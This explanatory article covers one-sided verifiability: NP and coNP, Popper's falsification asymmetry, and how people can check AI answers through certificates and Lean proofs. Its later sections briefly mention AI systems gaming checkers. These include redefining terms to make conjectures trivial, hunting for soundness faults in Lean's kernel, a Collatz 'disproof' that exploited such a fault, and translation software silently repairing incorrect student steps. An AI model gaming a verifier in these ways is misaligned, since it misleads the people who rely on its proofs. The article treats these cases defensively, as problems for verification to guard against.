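# One-sided verifiability: problems where a solution is easy to check but its absence is not

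## The maze example and the terms needed

A yes/no question has one-sided verifiability when a person can easily confirm one of the two possible answers but not the other. The topic draws on two fields. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by the number of steps needed to solve them. Research on human-AI decision making studies how people use an AI's advice, including when they accept wrong advice. Both fields apply when someone has to judge an AI's answer to a problem that is too hard or too tedious to solve alone.

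Suppose a person shows an AI a large maze and asks whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers "yes" and draws a path, the person can check the answer by tracing the path. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is correct, no matter how the AI found the path or how often it is wrong about other mazes. If the AI answers "no", there is no path to trace. The person can either trust the AI or search the whole maze, which is the work that asking the AI was meant to save.

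The AI may also answer "yes" and draw a path that runs through a wall. That path is no evidence of a way out, but the maze may still have one that the AI missed. For this reason, Fok and Weld (2023, revised 2024) wrote in *In Search of Verifiability* that the maze task "affords only one-sided verifiability", which is where the phrase comes from. The paper is about when an AI's explanations help the person who makes the final decision, and the maze is a task where they help unusually well. With many of the tasks that researchers in the field study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, the usual explanations do not let a person verify either answer.

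### Two small mazes

The two mazes below, A and B, are grids of four rows and four columns. The cell (2,3) is in row 2, column 3, counting from the top left. The # signs mark blocked cells. A move goes one cell up, down, left or right, and may not leave the grid or enter a blocked cell. The start, S, is at (1,1) and the exit, E, is at (4,4).

```
Maze A          Maze B

S . . .         S . . .
. # # #         # # # #
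. . . .         . . . .
. . . E         . . . E
```

Maze A has blocked cells at (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4). One way out is to move three cells down, then three cells right. No route is shorter, because the exit is three rows below the start and three columns to its right. Seven other routes reach the exit without visiting any cell twice, and all eight pass through the gap at (2,1).

Maze B has a fourth blocked cell in that gap, so row 2 is a wall from one side to the other. The walker moves one cell at a time, so any route from row 1 to row 4 would have to enter row 2. Maze B therefore has no way out.

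A path that goes three cells right from the start and then down breaks a rule in both mazes, because its fourth move enters the blocked cell (2,4). Only one of the mazes has a way out, and this illegal path doesn't help identify which one.

### Instances, certificates and checkers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a decision problem is a yes/no question about a class of objects, and an instance is one object from that class. For example, "Does this maze have a way out?" is a decision problem, and maze A is an instance of it. Every instance has a size, such as the number of cells in a maze.

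A second problem, map colouring, is hard in a way that mazes are not. Given a map, can every region be coloured with one of three colours so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour? An instance is one map, such as that of the United States, and its size is the number of regions and borders. A solution is a colouring that obeys the rule, just as a solution to a maze is a path that obeys the rules for moves.

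A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without solving the problem. For a "yes" answer, the solution itself is usually enough. *The P Versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official description of that problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, gives the formal version. It starts from a checking relation R(w, y), a fixed test that either holds or fails for an instance w and a proposed certificate y. For mazes, w is the grid, y is the path, and the test is whether the path begins at the start, makes only legal moves and ends at the exit. For maps, w is the map, y is the colouring, and the test is whether the colours on either side of each border differ.

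The checker is the person or program that carries out this test. The test takes little work in both cases. According to Fok and Weld, the work is proportional to the length of the path for the maze and to the number of borders for the colouring.

A proposed solution that breaks a rule, like the path that runs into (2,4), is a failed certificate. A proof of unsolvability, by contrast, is a certificate for the answer "no solution exists". One example is the argument about row 2 of maze B. A reader can verify it by checking four cells and agreeing that nobody can step over a row, without trying any paths.

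Some maps have an equally short proof that three colours are not enough. Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg each share a border with the other three, so any map that shows all four countries needs at least four colours.

So a "no" can be proved. But while a solution is itself a certificate for "yes", a "no" needs a separate argument, and for some problems nobody knows how to keep that argument short.

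### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists define "cheaply" and "short" by how the work grows as instances get larger. A method runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number k, it finishes on every instance of size n, even the hardest, within nᵏ + k steps. The same k must work for all n.

Searching a maze meets this standard. A program can start at S, mark every cell it reaches and look at the four neighbours of each marked cell once. That takes at most 4n looks for a maze of n cells, or 10,000 for a grid of 50 by 50. Trying every three-colouring of a map does not meet the standard, because a map with n regions has 3ⁿ possible colourings, legal and illegal, so each extra region triples the work. A map with 50 regions has about 7 × 10²³ colourings.

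Polynomial time is an imperfect stand-in for "fast". Cook points out that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could never finish even for n = 10. But he defends the working assumption that a natural problem has a practical method exactly when it has a polynomial-time one.

NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can test in polynomial time. In Cook's definition a problem is in NP if there are a number k and a polynomial-time checking relation R such that, for every instance w,

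w has the answer "yes" ⇔ there is a y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ for which R(w, y) holds.

The bars stand for length. The condition |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ limits how long the certificate can be relative to the instance, since a quick test is of little use if the certificate is too long to read. A path through a maze can meet this condition. If the path visits a cell twice, one can cut out the loop and still reach the exit, so a maze that has a way out has one with fewer moves than the maze has cells. A colouring also meets the condition, because it is just a list with one colour per region. Both problems are therefore in NP.

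The two-way arrow in the definition is easy to misread. It means that when the answer is "no", every y fails the test, but it does not give a checker any single thing that would show that they all fail.

The older definition, which gave NP its name ("nondeterministic polynomial time"), has the same asymmetry. It uses an imaginary machine that can have several possible moves at each step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer is "yes" if at least one of the machine's possible runs accepts, and "no" if all of them reject.

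Popular accounts tend to leave out this asymmetry. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* page describes NP as "easy to check", and Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrates the idea with a jigsaw puzzle. Finding the arrangement may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see whether a proposed arrangement is correct. Both accounts are right about proposed solutions, but you can't tell just by looking at loose pieces that they cannot fit together.

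coNP is the mirror image, the class of yes/no problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a checker can test in polynomial time. The maze problem is in coNP as well as in NP. Cook lists connectivity, the general form of the question whether one point can be reached from another, among the problems with practical polynomial-time methods. Any problem with such a method belongs to both classes, because the checker can ignore the certificate and simply solve the instance.

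Three-colouring is in NP but seems not to be in coNP, though nobody knows for certain. The four countries above do not settle the question, because membership in coNP requires a short certificate for every map that cannot be three-coloured, and maps can fail for different reasons.

Nevada and its neighbours cannot be coloured with three colours either, but no four of these states all border one another, so the argument from Luxembourg does not apply. California, Oregon, Idaho, Utah and Arizona form a closed ring around Nevada. Once Nevada has a colour, the ring has to alternate between the other two, which is impossible with five states. This proof is also short, but it is of a different kind, and no one has found a kind of short proof that covers every map that cannot be coloured with three colours.

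Most complexity theorists suspect that none exists. Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if any NP-complete problem were in coNP, then NP and coNP would be the same class. They are commonly believed to differ, but the question is open.

### A program and a person find different checks easy

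All of these definitions count the steps of a program. A person has different strengths, and this changes what one-sidedness amounts to in practice.

The asymmetry hardly matters for a program that has the maze as a grid of cells. The program can check a path, and it can check a "no" by running the search itself, which takes negligible time for 50 by 50 cells. A "no" is much harder to check for a person looking at the same maze on a screen.

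*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the maze experiments that Fok and Weld had in mind. The mazes were small (10 by 10), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50), and the researchers first tested candidate mazes on six people without AI help. They kept a small maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one person got it wrong. They were selecting for difficulty to people, since all three sizes are trivial for a computer.

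Fok and Weld compare maze solving with three-colouring. They describe both as slow to solve and fast to check, and say that the maze task resembles an NP-complete problem. The resemblance is fair for a person searching by eye but loose in the formal sense, because a program can solve mazes quickly, while no one has found a polynomial-time method for three-colouring.

The form of the certificate matters too. Participants in the experiments had to say which of four exits was the true one, a slightly different question from whether there is any way out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and a path to it, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. One group of 170 people saw the path as a highlighted line on the maze. Another 170 saw the same information as a list of words beside the maze, such as "left, left, up, right, down".

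Vasconcelos and colleagues found that on the medium and large mazes, people who had the list accepted the AI's wrong answers more often than people who had the line. In an exploratory comparison, they found no difference between having the list and having no path. The list would be the better format for a program, which would need one lookup per word, whereas a coloured line in a picture would first need image processing.

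The program has an even greater advantage in arithmetic. One of Cook's examples of a problem in NP is whether a number is composite, meaning it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. The certificate is such a divisor. A person with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 89 divides 8,633. If the numbers have several hundred digits, a computer still does the division at once, but a person working by hand would probably make a mistake.

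Fok and Weld observe that a person also needs some understanding of what makes a path valid in order to verify one. Someone who wrongly believes that diagonal moves are legal will confidently approve a path that passes between two blocked cells touching at a corner, even after tracing every step.

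## Deciding what kind of claim the answer makes

The two answers to whether a maze can be solved differ in logical form. "Yes" means there is a legal path from the start to the exit. "No" means every path either breaks a rule or misses the exit. Logicians call a claim of the form "there is an x such that ..." existential, and a claim of the form "for every x ..." universal. One example proves an existential claim, and one counterexample disproves a universal claim. A person judging an AI's answer can therefore start by rewriting it in one of these forms to see whether a single example could prove or disprove it.

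Everyday wording often obscures whether a claim is universal or existential. If an AI says you need at least two buses to reach the airport, it is claiming that no single bus will get you there. That is a universal claim, and one direct bus would disprove it. "It is safe to delete this file" is also universal, because it means that no program on the computer needs the file. "This photo appeared online before 2020" is existential, and one reliably dated web page showing it would prove the claim.

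An existential claim is easy to confirm only when the AI supplies an example. A programmer can test "the program crashes when the input file is empty" in a minute, but would have to search for the bug if the AI said only "there is a bug somewhere in this program."

### Popper's asymmetry

In his 1930s book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this difference. He proposed that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. He restated the argument and replied to its critics in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1996).

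A strictly universal claim, such as "all swans are white", covers all places and times. Popper held that the laws of physics have the same form. No finite number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan disproves it. One captured animal would prove a purely existential claim such as "there is a sea serpent", but no number of failed searches could disprove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns: someone who fails to see one in a particular place has not ruled out unicorns somewhere else.

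An existential claim is easier to test when it comes with instructions for where or how to look. Popper's example is "there exists an element with the atomic number 72". If this claim stood alone, no failed search would count against it, since the next attempt might produce the element. But chemists had a theory that indicated how to find the element, and a failure to find it that way would have counted against the theory. Similarly, if an AI reports a bug in the ten lines that read dates, and a careful reader finds nothing wrong there, that is evidence against the report, whereas no such search would refute a report of a bug "somewhere" in the code.

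### Objections to the asymmetry

Some critics replied that the asymmetry is only a matter of words. Disproving a claim proves its denial, so the black swan that disproves "all swans are white" also proves "there is a swan that is not white". Popper accepted this but denied that it makes the two kinds of claim equivalent. If all swans are white, then this swan is white, and if this swan is white, then some swan is white. Neither inference holds in reverse, so the universal claim is stronger, which is why scientists want universal laws and why such laws can explain so much.

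Someone judging an AI's answer can use the critics' point that rewording a question does not change which evidence is easy to check. "Is there a way out of this maze?" and "Does every path fail?" are opposite questions, but a legal path to the exit settles both, the first with a "yes" and the second with a "no". In complexity theory, swapping the two answers turns a problem in NP into a problem in coNP, and the certificate stays the same.

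Another objection is that observations can be wrong. The black swan may have been a white one covered in oil. Popper agrees that, for this reason, no refutation is ever quite certain. But even if every observation is correct, a set of observations can disprove a universal law but cannot prove one.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a more serious difficulty in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments and the surroundings to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

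Astronomers met this problem twice. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, but they kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

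Popper concedes that a test refutes only a system of assumptions, and that blaming one of them is a guess. Scientists can make better guesses by testing two rival hypotheses under the same background assumptions, and by varying those assumptions from test to test. He does not think this affects the asymmetry, because even someone who took all the background assumptions for granted could not prove a universal law from finitely many observations.

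How much this matters for an AI's answer depends on how many assumptions the check needs. A person can check a path through a maze with only the drawing and the rules. If a program fails a test, the fault may lie in the program, the test, or the computer that ran it. So a programmer who receives a supposed counterexample to the claim that a program works should repeat it under clean conditions before believing it.

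### Endless searches and finite ones

Popper's asymmetry depends on a domain that nobody can search completely. Computer science has an exact version of this. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. But running it can't confirm that it never halts, because a program that has run for a year might stop in the next second.

Some programs that never halt are easy to recognise, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input.

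Halting is a semi-decidable problem. Some method always stops and reports "yes" when the answer is "yes", and never reports "yes" wrongly, but may run forever when the answer is "no". If a method of this kind also existed for the "no" answers, one could alternate steps of the two methods. One of them would always stop, which would settle every case. Turing's result rules this out, so no such method exists for recognising the programs that run forever.

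A weaker kind of success is still possible. According to *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017), a method solves an empirical problem if its answers converge to the truth as information comes in. Someone watching a program can meet this standard by answering "it runs forever" until the program stops, then switching to "it halts". They change their answer at most once and always end up with the right one. But while the program is still running, nobody can tell whether the answer will have to change.

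A maze is different because it has finitely many paths that visit no cell twice, so a complete search eventually ends and shows whether a route exists. The same is true of colouring a map. One-sidedness in these problems is only a matter of how long the search takes, whereas with halting no amount of time is sure to be enough.

It matters whether an answer's claim includes a limit, because a limit can turn an endless search into a finite one. If "this program hangs" means that it runs forever, nobody can confirm that by watching, but anyone with a stopwatch can check the claim that it gives no result within ten seconds.

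### Claims that mix "all" and "some"

Many claims combine "there is" with "every". Alchemists believed that there was a philosopher's stone that could turn every base metal into gold. Producing the stone would not be enough to confirm this, because someone would still have to try it on every base metal. The claim that White has a winning move in chess has the same structure, because White must be able to win after that move whatever Black replies. An AI can name the move in a second, but the person checking it has to consider every reply and White's answer to each. A "there is" claim is easy to confirm only if little checking remains once the AI has produced the example.

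A claim that every X has some Y can be hard both to prove and to disprove. Philosophers in the 1950s debated the example "Every substance has a solvent." Proving it would require testing every substance, and disproving it would require showing that no possible liquid dissolves some particular substance. Nobody can run all the tests needed for either. Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, accepted that most claims mixing "every" and "some" are unfalsifiable in this way, though not all.

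J. W. N. Watkins argued that, on Hempel's theory of confirmation, evidence could support the claim about solvents but never count against it. Hempel replied that on his theory any evidence that supports the denial of a claim counts against the claim. If a substance failed to dissolve in any liquid in a long series of trials, that result would count against the claim about solvents without disproving it.

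Popper used two conjectures about prime numbers to show how small the difference between a testable and an untestable claim can be. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The twin-prime conjecture is that, however far one counts, there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Popper wrote both in the form "for every x there is a y", where x and y are whole numbers from 1 upwards:

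```
Goldbach:     x + y  and  (2 + x) − y  are both prime
Twin primes:  x + y  and  (2 + x) + y  are both prime
```

When x = 13 and y = 4, the formula for Goldbach's conjecture gives the primes 17 and 11, which add up to 28, and the formula for the twin-prime conjecture gives 17 and 19. The formulas differ only in one sign, but that sign determines whether a search has to end. With the minus sign, a large y makes the second number too small to be prime, so at most twelve values of y need checking when x is 13. If all twelve had failed, Goldbach's conjecture would be false. With the plus sign, y can grow without limit, so checking a million values without finding a pair would not rule out finding one later.

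A person who inspects numbers one by one could refute Goldbach's conjecture but not the twin-prime conjecture, and could prove neither. Popper adds that new knowledge could change this. Suppose mathematicians proved that the next pair of twin primes above x, if there is one, must come before some limit that they can calculate from x. A search up to that limit could then show that no further pair exists. A mathematical proof can settle either conjecture without inspecting the numbers one by one.

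### "Shortest", "best" and "only"

The answer "This is the shortest path, and it has k moves" makes an existential claim, that there is a path with k moves, and a universal claim, that no path has fewer. A person can confirm the existential claim by tracing the path and counting the moves. Confirming the universal claim requires ruling out every shorter path, although finding a single shorter path would disprove it.

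Maze A from the previous section shows the difference if the start moves to the top right corner, cell (1,4), and the exit stays at (4,4). The shortest route now has nine moves: three left, three down and three right. Anyone can check this route by tracing it, but showing that no shorter route exists takes an argument. Every route has to pass through the gap at (2,1). The gap is at least four moves from the start, because it is one row down and three columns to the left. The exit is at least five moves from the gap, because it is two rows down and three columns to the right. Therefore every route has at least nine moves.

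A large maze rarely has such a gap, but a program can label every cell with its distance from the start. Those labels can serve as a proof that no shorter path exists.

Words such as "cheapest" and "only" also combine an existence claim with a universal one. "The cheapest flight costs £80" means that there is a flight at £80 and that none costs less. "This is the only solution" means that it is a solution and that nothing else is. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the task was designed so that only one of the four exits was the true one, so a participant who found a legal path to one exit did not have to rule out the other three.

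Fok and Weld propose a variant of the task without this advantage. The maze has three exits, and the task is to find which one has the shortest legal path from the start. The AI recommends one exit and draws a path to it. They conjecture that the drawing would not produce complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The drawing hardly reduces the work of checking the answer, because the person still has to work out how far away the other two exits are. They also conjecture that drawing the shortest legal paths to all three exits would be enough. They report no experiment testing either conjecture.

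The reason given for the first conjecture is sound, since a path to one exit carries no information about the others. The second conjecture needs more care, because the drawings alone do not show that each path is the shortest. Suppose the AI draws paths of 30 moves to the north exit, 34 to the east exit and 41 to the south exit, and recommends the north exit. A person can trace the lines to confirm that the exits are at most 30, 34 and 41 moves away. But if the shortest path to the north exit is 30 moves and the AI has overlooked a 25-move path to the east exit, all three drawings would pass this check and the recommendation would still be wrong. To be sure of the recommendation, the person would have to rule out any path of fewer than 30 moves to the east or south exit.

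The conjecture might still be true, because it is about how well people perform, not what they can prove. Whether it is true would depend largely on the kind of mistake the AI makes. If it tends to draw lines through walls or miscount, three drawings would expose most of its errors. If it tends to overlook shortcuts, the drawings would help only people who notice the shortcuts themselves.

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation can be useful without being complete. They suggest that in the ordinary maze task, highlighting 90% of the path might be enough, since the person could easily find the rest. That seems plausible for an existential claim, because a person who completes the path has a full certificate. Three drawn paths leave a different kind of gap, because every undrawn path could be a shortcut and there may be a great many of them.

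### Matching the evidence to the claim

An AI may also offer evidence for an existential claim when its answer makes a different kind of claim. Fok and Weld compare two tasks in which the AI highlights passages in a text. In one, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the source needs only that sentence to verify the answer. In the other, the AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It wrongly answers "positive" about a review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise proves only that the review contains praise, so the reader has to read the whole review to check whether it is positive.

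A theorem about all whole numbers is a universal claim, so no list of examples would prove it. But "there is a proof of this theorem" is an existential claim, and a proof with every step written out confirms it. A reader who is given the proof can check its steps instead of looking for counterexamples to the theorem.

The table below applies this to some common answers, assuming the AI supplies the input, case, schedule or passage it refers to.

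| AI's answer | The claim in full | Cheap | Costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This program has a bug." | There is an input that gives a wrong result. | Confirming it, by running that input | Showing that no input gives a wrong result |
| "This program has no bugs." | Every input gives the right result. | Disproving it, with one bad input | Confirming it for every input |
| "This is a counterexample to the rule." | There is a case that breaks the rule. | Confirming it, if the case is easy to test | Showing that the rule has no counterexamples |
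| "This theorem is true." | The statement holds in every case. | Disproving it, if someone finds a counterexample that is easy to test | Confirming it without a proof |
| "This schedule is optimal." | There is a schedule with this cost, and none costs less. | Confirming that the schedule works and has the stated cost | Confirming that no schedule costs less |
| "This source states the fact." | There is a passage in the source that states it. | Confirming it, by reading the passage | Showing that no source states it |

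## Checking a proposed solution

When an AI answers "yes" and supplies a solution, a person can confirm the answer in four steps:

1. Fix the instance, using the original maze, map or formula and not the AI's copy of it.
2. List every rule that a solution has to obey.
3. Test the solution against each rule.
4. Accept it only if it passes every test.

### A path

Maze A is the four-by-four grid with blocked cells at (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4). Suppose the AI proposes the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3), (3,4), (4,4). Four rules produce 15 tests:

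| Rule | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The first cell is the start, (1,1). | 1 | 1 |
| The last cell is the exit, (4,4). | 1 | 1 |
| Every cell on the list is an open cell of the grid. | 7 | 7 |
| Each cell after the first is one step up, down, left or right from the cell before it. | 6 | 6 |

The path passes all 15, so maze A has a way out.

The check needs all four rules. Maze B, where (2,1) is also blocked, has no way out, but a check missing any one rule would approve some path there. Without the first rule, a path could begin below the wall at (3,1). Without the second, the single move from (1,1) to (1,2) would pass. Without the third, a path could go through the wall, and without the fourth, it could jump over the wall.

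Checking a path of m moves takes 2m + 3 tests. A path that visits no cell twice has fewer moves than the maze has cells, so checking it in a maze of n cells takes at most 2n + 1 tests. For a 50 by 50 grid, that is 5,001 tests.

### A colouring and an assignment

Computer scientists usually treat a map as a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Each region becomes a point and each shared border becomes an edge. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland form a graph with five points and seven edges. Suppose the AI colours Belgium and Switzerland red, France blue, and Germany and Italy green. The checker makes one test per edge:

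| Edge | Colours | Different? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium–France | red, blue | yes |
| Belgium–Germany | red, green | yes |
| France–Germany | blue, green | yes |
| France–Italy | blue, green | yes |
| France–Switzerland | blue, red | yes |
| Germany–Switzerland | green, red | yes |
| Italy–Switzerland | green, red | yes |

The colouring is therefore correct. A graph with n points has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, so a map with 50 regions needs at most 1,225 of these tests.

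The same procedure works for SAT, short for satisfiability, the problem of whether some true/false setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. An example is

(x or y)(x or not y)(not x or z).

Each bracket is a clause. The formula is true if every clause is true, and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is. Suppose the AI proposes making x and z true. The first two clauses are true because x is true. In the third, "not x" is false, but the clause is true because z is true. Checking the proposal took three tests, one for each clause. The AI did not give a value for y, but the formula is true whatever y is.

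The work of checking an assignment grows in proportion to the length of the formula, even when finding the assignment would take far longer.

### Why the source of the solution does not matter

None of these tests involves the AI, so a path found by luck is as good as one found by reasoning.

Fok and Weld use an example to show how useful even a very unreliable AI can be. A person who classifies images with 80% accuracy works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images alone. The expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, which is higher than either achieves alone. The calculation assumes that the person is also 80% accurate on the images the AI gets wrong.

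Researchers often want an AI's explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, this matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and others can still check the justification. A list of the numerical weights in a large model may be perfectly faithful, but nobody could confirm a decision by reading it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the AI will do on the next problem, because a correct answer reached by luck doesn't show that the AI will get the next one right.

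In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture was that a map given by polynomial formulas can be undone by other polynomial formulas if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample is an explicit map in three dimensions. To check it, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map independently with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, without relying on how Claude had found it.

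### Checking the wrong thing

The path through maze A passes 14 of its 15 tests in maze B and fails only because (2,1) is blocked. Suppose the AI is given maze B, overlooks the blocked cell and redraws the maze with (2,1) open. A person who checks the path against the AI's drawing will find no fault and will wrongly conclude that maze B has a way out.

The same thing can happen with much more rigorous checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one that people had in mind.

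*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a textbook theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. One version is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty, and a function on an empty set has no values and so no maximum. The third puts "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order, so it means only that for each point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. Choosing x = y proves this. Lean would accept that proof, even though it does not establish the textbook theorem.

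Such errors are common even in work that experts review. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. In 140 cases the person or program translating the problem had misrepresented it, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 errors came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers or operations. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients above the highest power to be odd. Those are all 0, so no polynomial could satisfy it.

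Not every mismatch leads to a false success. An audit of 100 statements in the collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof could pass without establishing the real claim.

Translation software can also correct a mistake that the checker was supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) reports on a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A typical cause was a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not process the step as written, so the software repaired it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, and Lean checked the repaired version instead.

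### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 124 that the proof checker Lean accepted. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement.

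Bloom replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and the AI had solved the easier one. The proof did not seem to apply to the harder version, which came from the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have made a mistake when he restated the problem in 1997.

According to *Formal Conjectures*, a second mismatch was an unintended extra assumption in the original Lean statement. An extra assumption normally makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof did not use this one, so the proof also worked without it. Lean correctly verified that every step followed, but people had to establish which question the proof had answered.

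*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers ran an AI agent on 700 of the Erdős problems then listed as open, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers, which were written in ordinary mathematical prose. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. The other 50 relied on a different reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. This happened partly because the researchers had not given the agent the definitions on Bloom's website, so such answers may be less common from an AI that has them.

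In one case, Erdős himself had mistakenly left out a condition on the size of a graph in his paper. The website had copied the problem accurately, and the team discovered the omission only by asking outside experts. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped, since a proof assistant takes the statement as given.

### Getting the statement right

One safeguard is to test the formal rules on cases with known answers. A new maze checker should accept the legal path in maze A and reject the same path in maze B. The *Formal Conjectures* collection does this with 2,144 small test statements, most of which have proofs. Its maintainers also run automated provers on the open problems. When a prover succeeds, they inspect the result by hand and usually find that the problem was badly stated.

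Writing the statement before anyone has a solution also helps, because nobody can then fit the statement to the result. The Jacobian conjecture was already in the collection when the counterexample appeared, and a Lean proof confirmed the counterexample against that statement.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean. The benchmark uses a program called Comparator to keep an AI from changing a conjecture. Comparator holds a trusted copy of each conjecture and accepts only a proof of the identical statement. It also compares the definitions the statement relies on, because an AI could otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

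A formal statement may be correct but weaker than the announced result. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method for SAT must take exponential time on the hardest formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the accompanying Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the main theorem. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but a Lean proof of it does not confirm the faster running time that OpenAI announced.

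### Faults in the checker

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if every true claim has evidence that it will accept.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe weaknesses of both kinds in earlier benchmarks that use specially written checking programs. In July 2026 the maintainers of one benchmark removed two problems because the programs for them could not reliably recognise correct solutions, which is a failure of completeness. Another benchmark, HorizonMath, accepts a formula if its value matches a number computed to high precision. A wrong formula might match by chance, so HorizonMath's creators advise treating accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

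The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which Lean accepted. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a soundness fault in Lean's kernel, according to the Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the fault.

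The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that a malicious program could have used the fault to prove any statement, even with Comparator in place. The independent checker nanoda did not share the fault, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two independent checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident, but their agreement is weaker evidence when someone, or an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted, has searched for faults in both. A person can rely on an AI's proof without trusting the AI only if the checker is sound.

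### Certificates too long to read

Even a correct certificate may be too long for a person to check. In 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need more than 400 eight-hour days to read the Lean version.

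A proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof, so a person only has to read the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### Partial certificates

An AI may supply only part of a solution. Fok and Weld, for example, suggest highlighting 90% of the path through a maze. The checker then has to test that part and solve a smaller problem to find the rest.

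Suppose the AI draws only the first four cells of the path through maze A, ending at (3,2). The checker can make eight of the 15 tests: one for the start, four for open cells and three for single steps. The person must still get from (3,2) to the exit. Once they find the last three cells, the checker can make the other seven tests. The partial path saves some searching, but the full path still needs all 15 tests.

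A partial path can be legal without being part of a solution. In maze A, the cells (1,1), (1,2), (1,3) pass every test that applies to them but lead into a dead end. A person who cannot complete a partial path has to consider that it contains a wrong turn, and may have to start again from the entrance.

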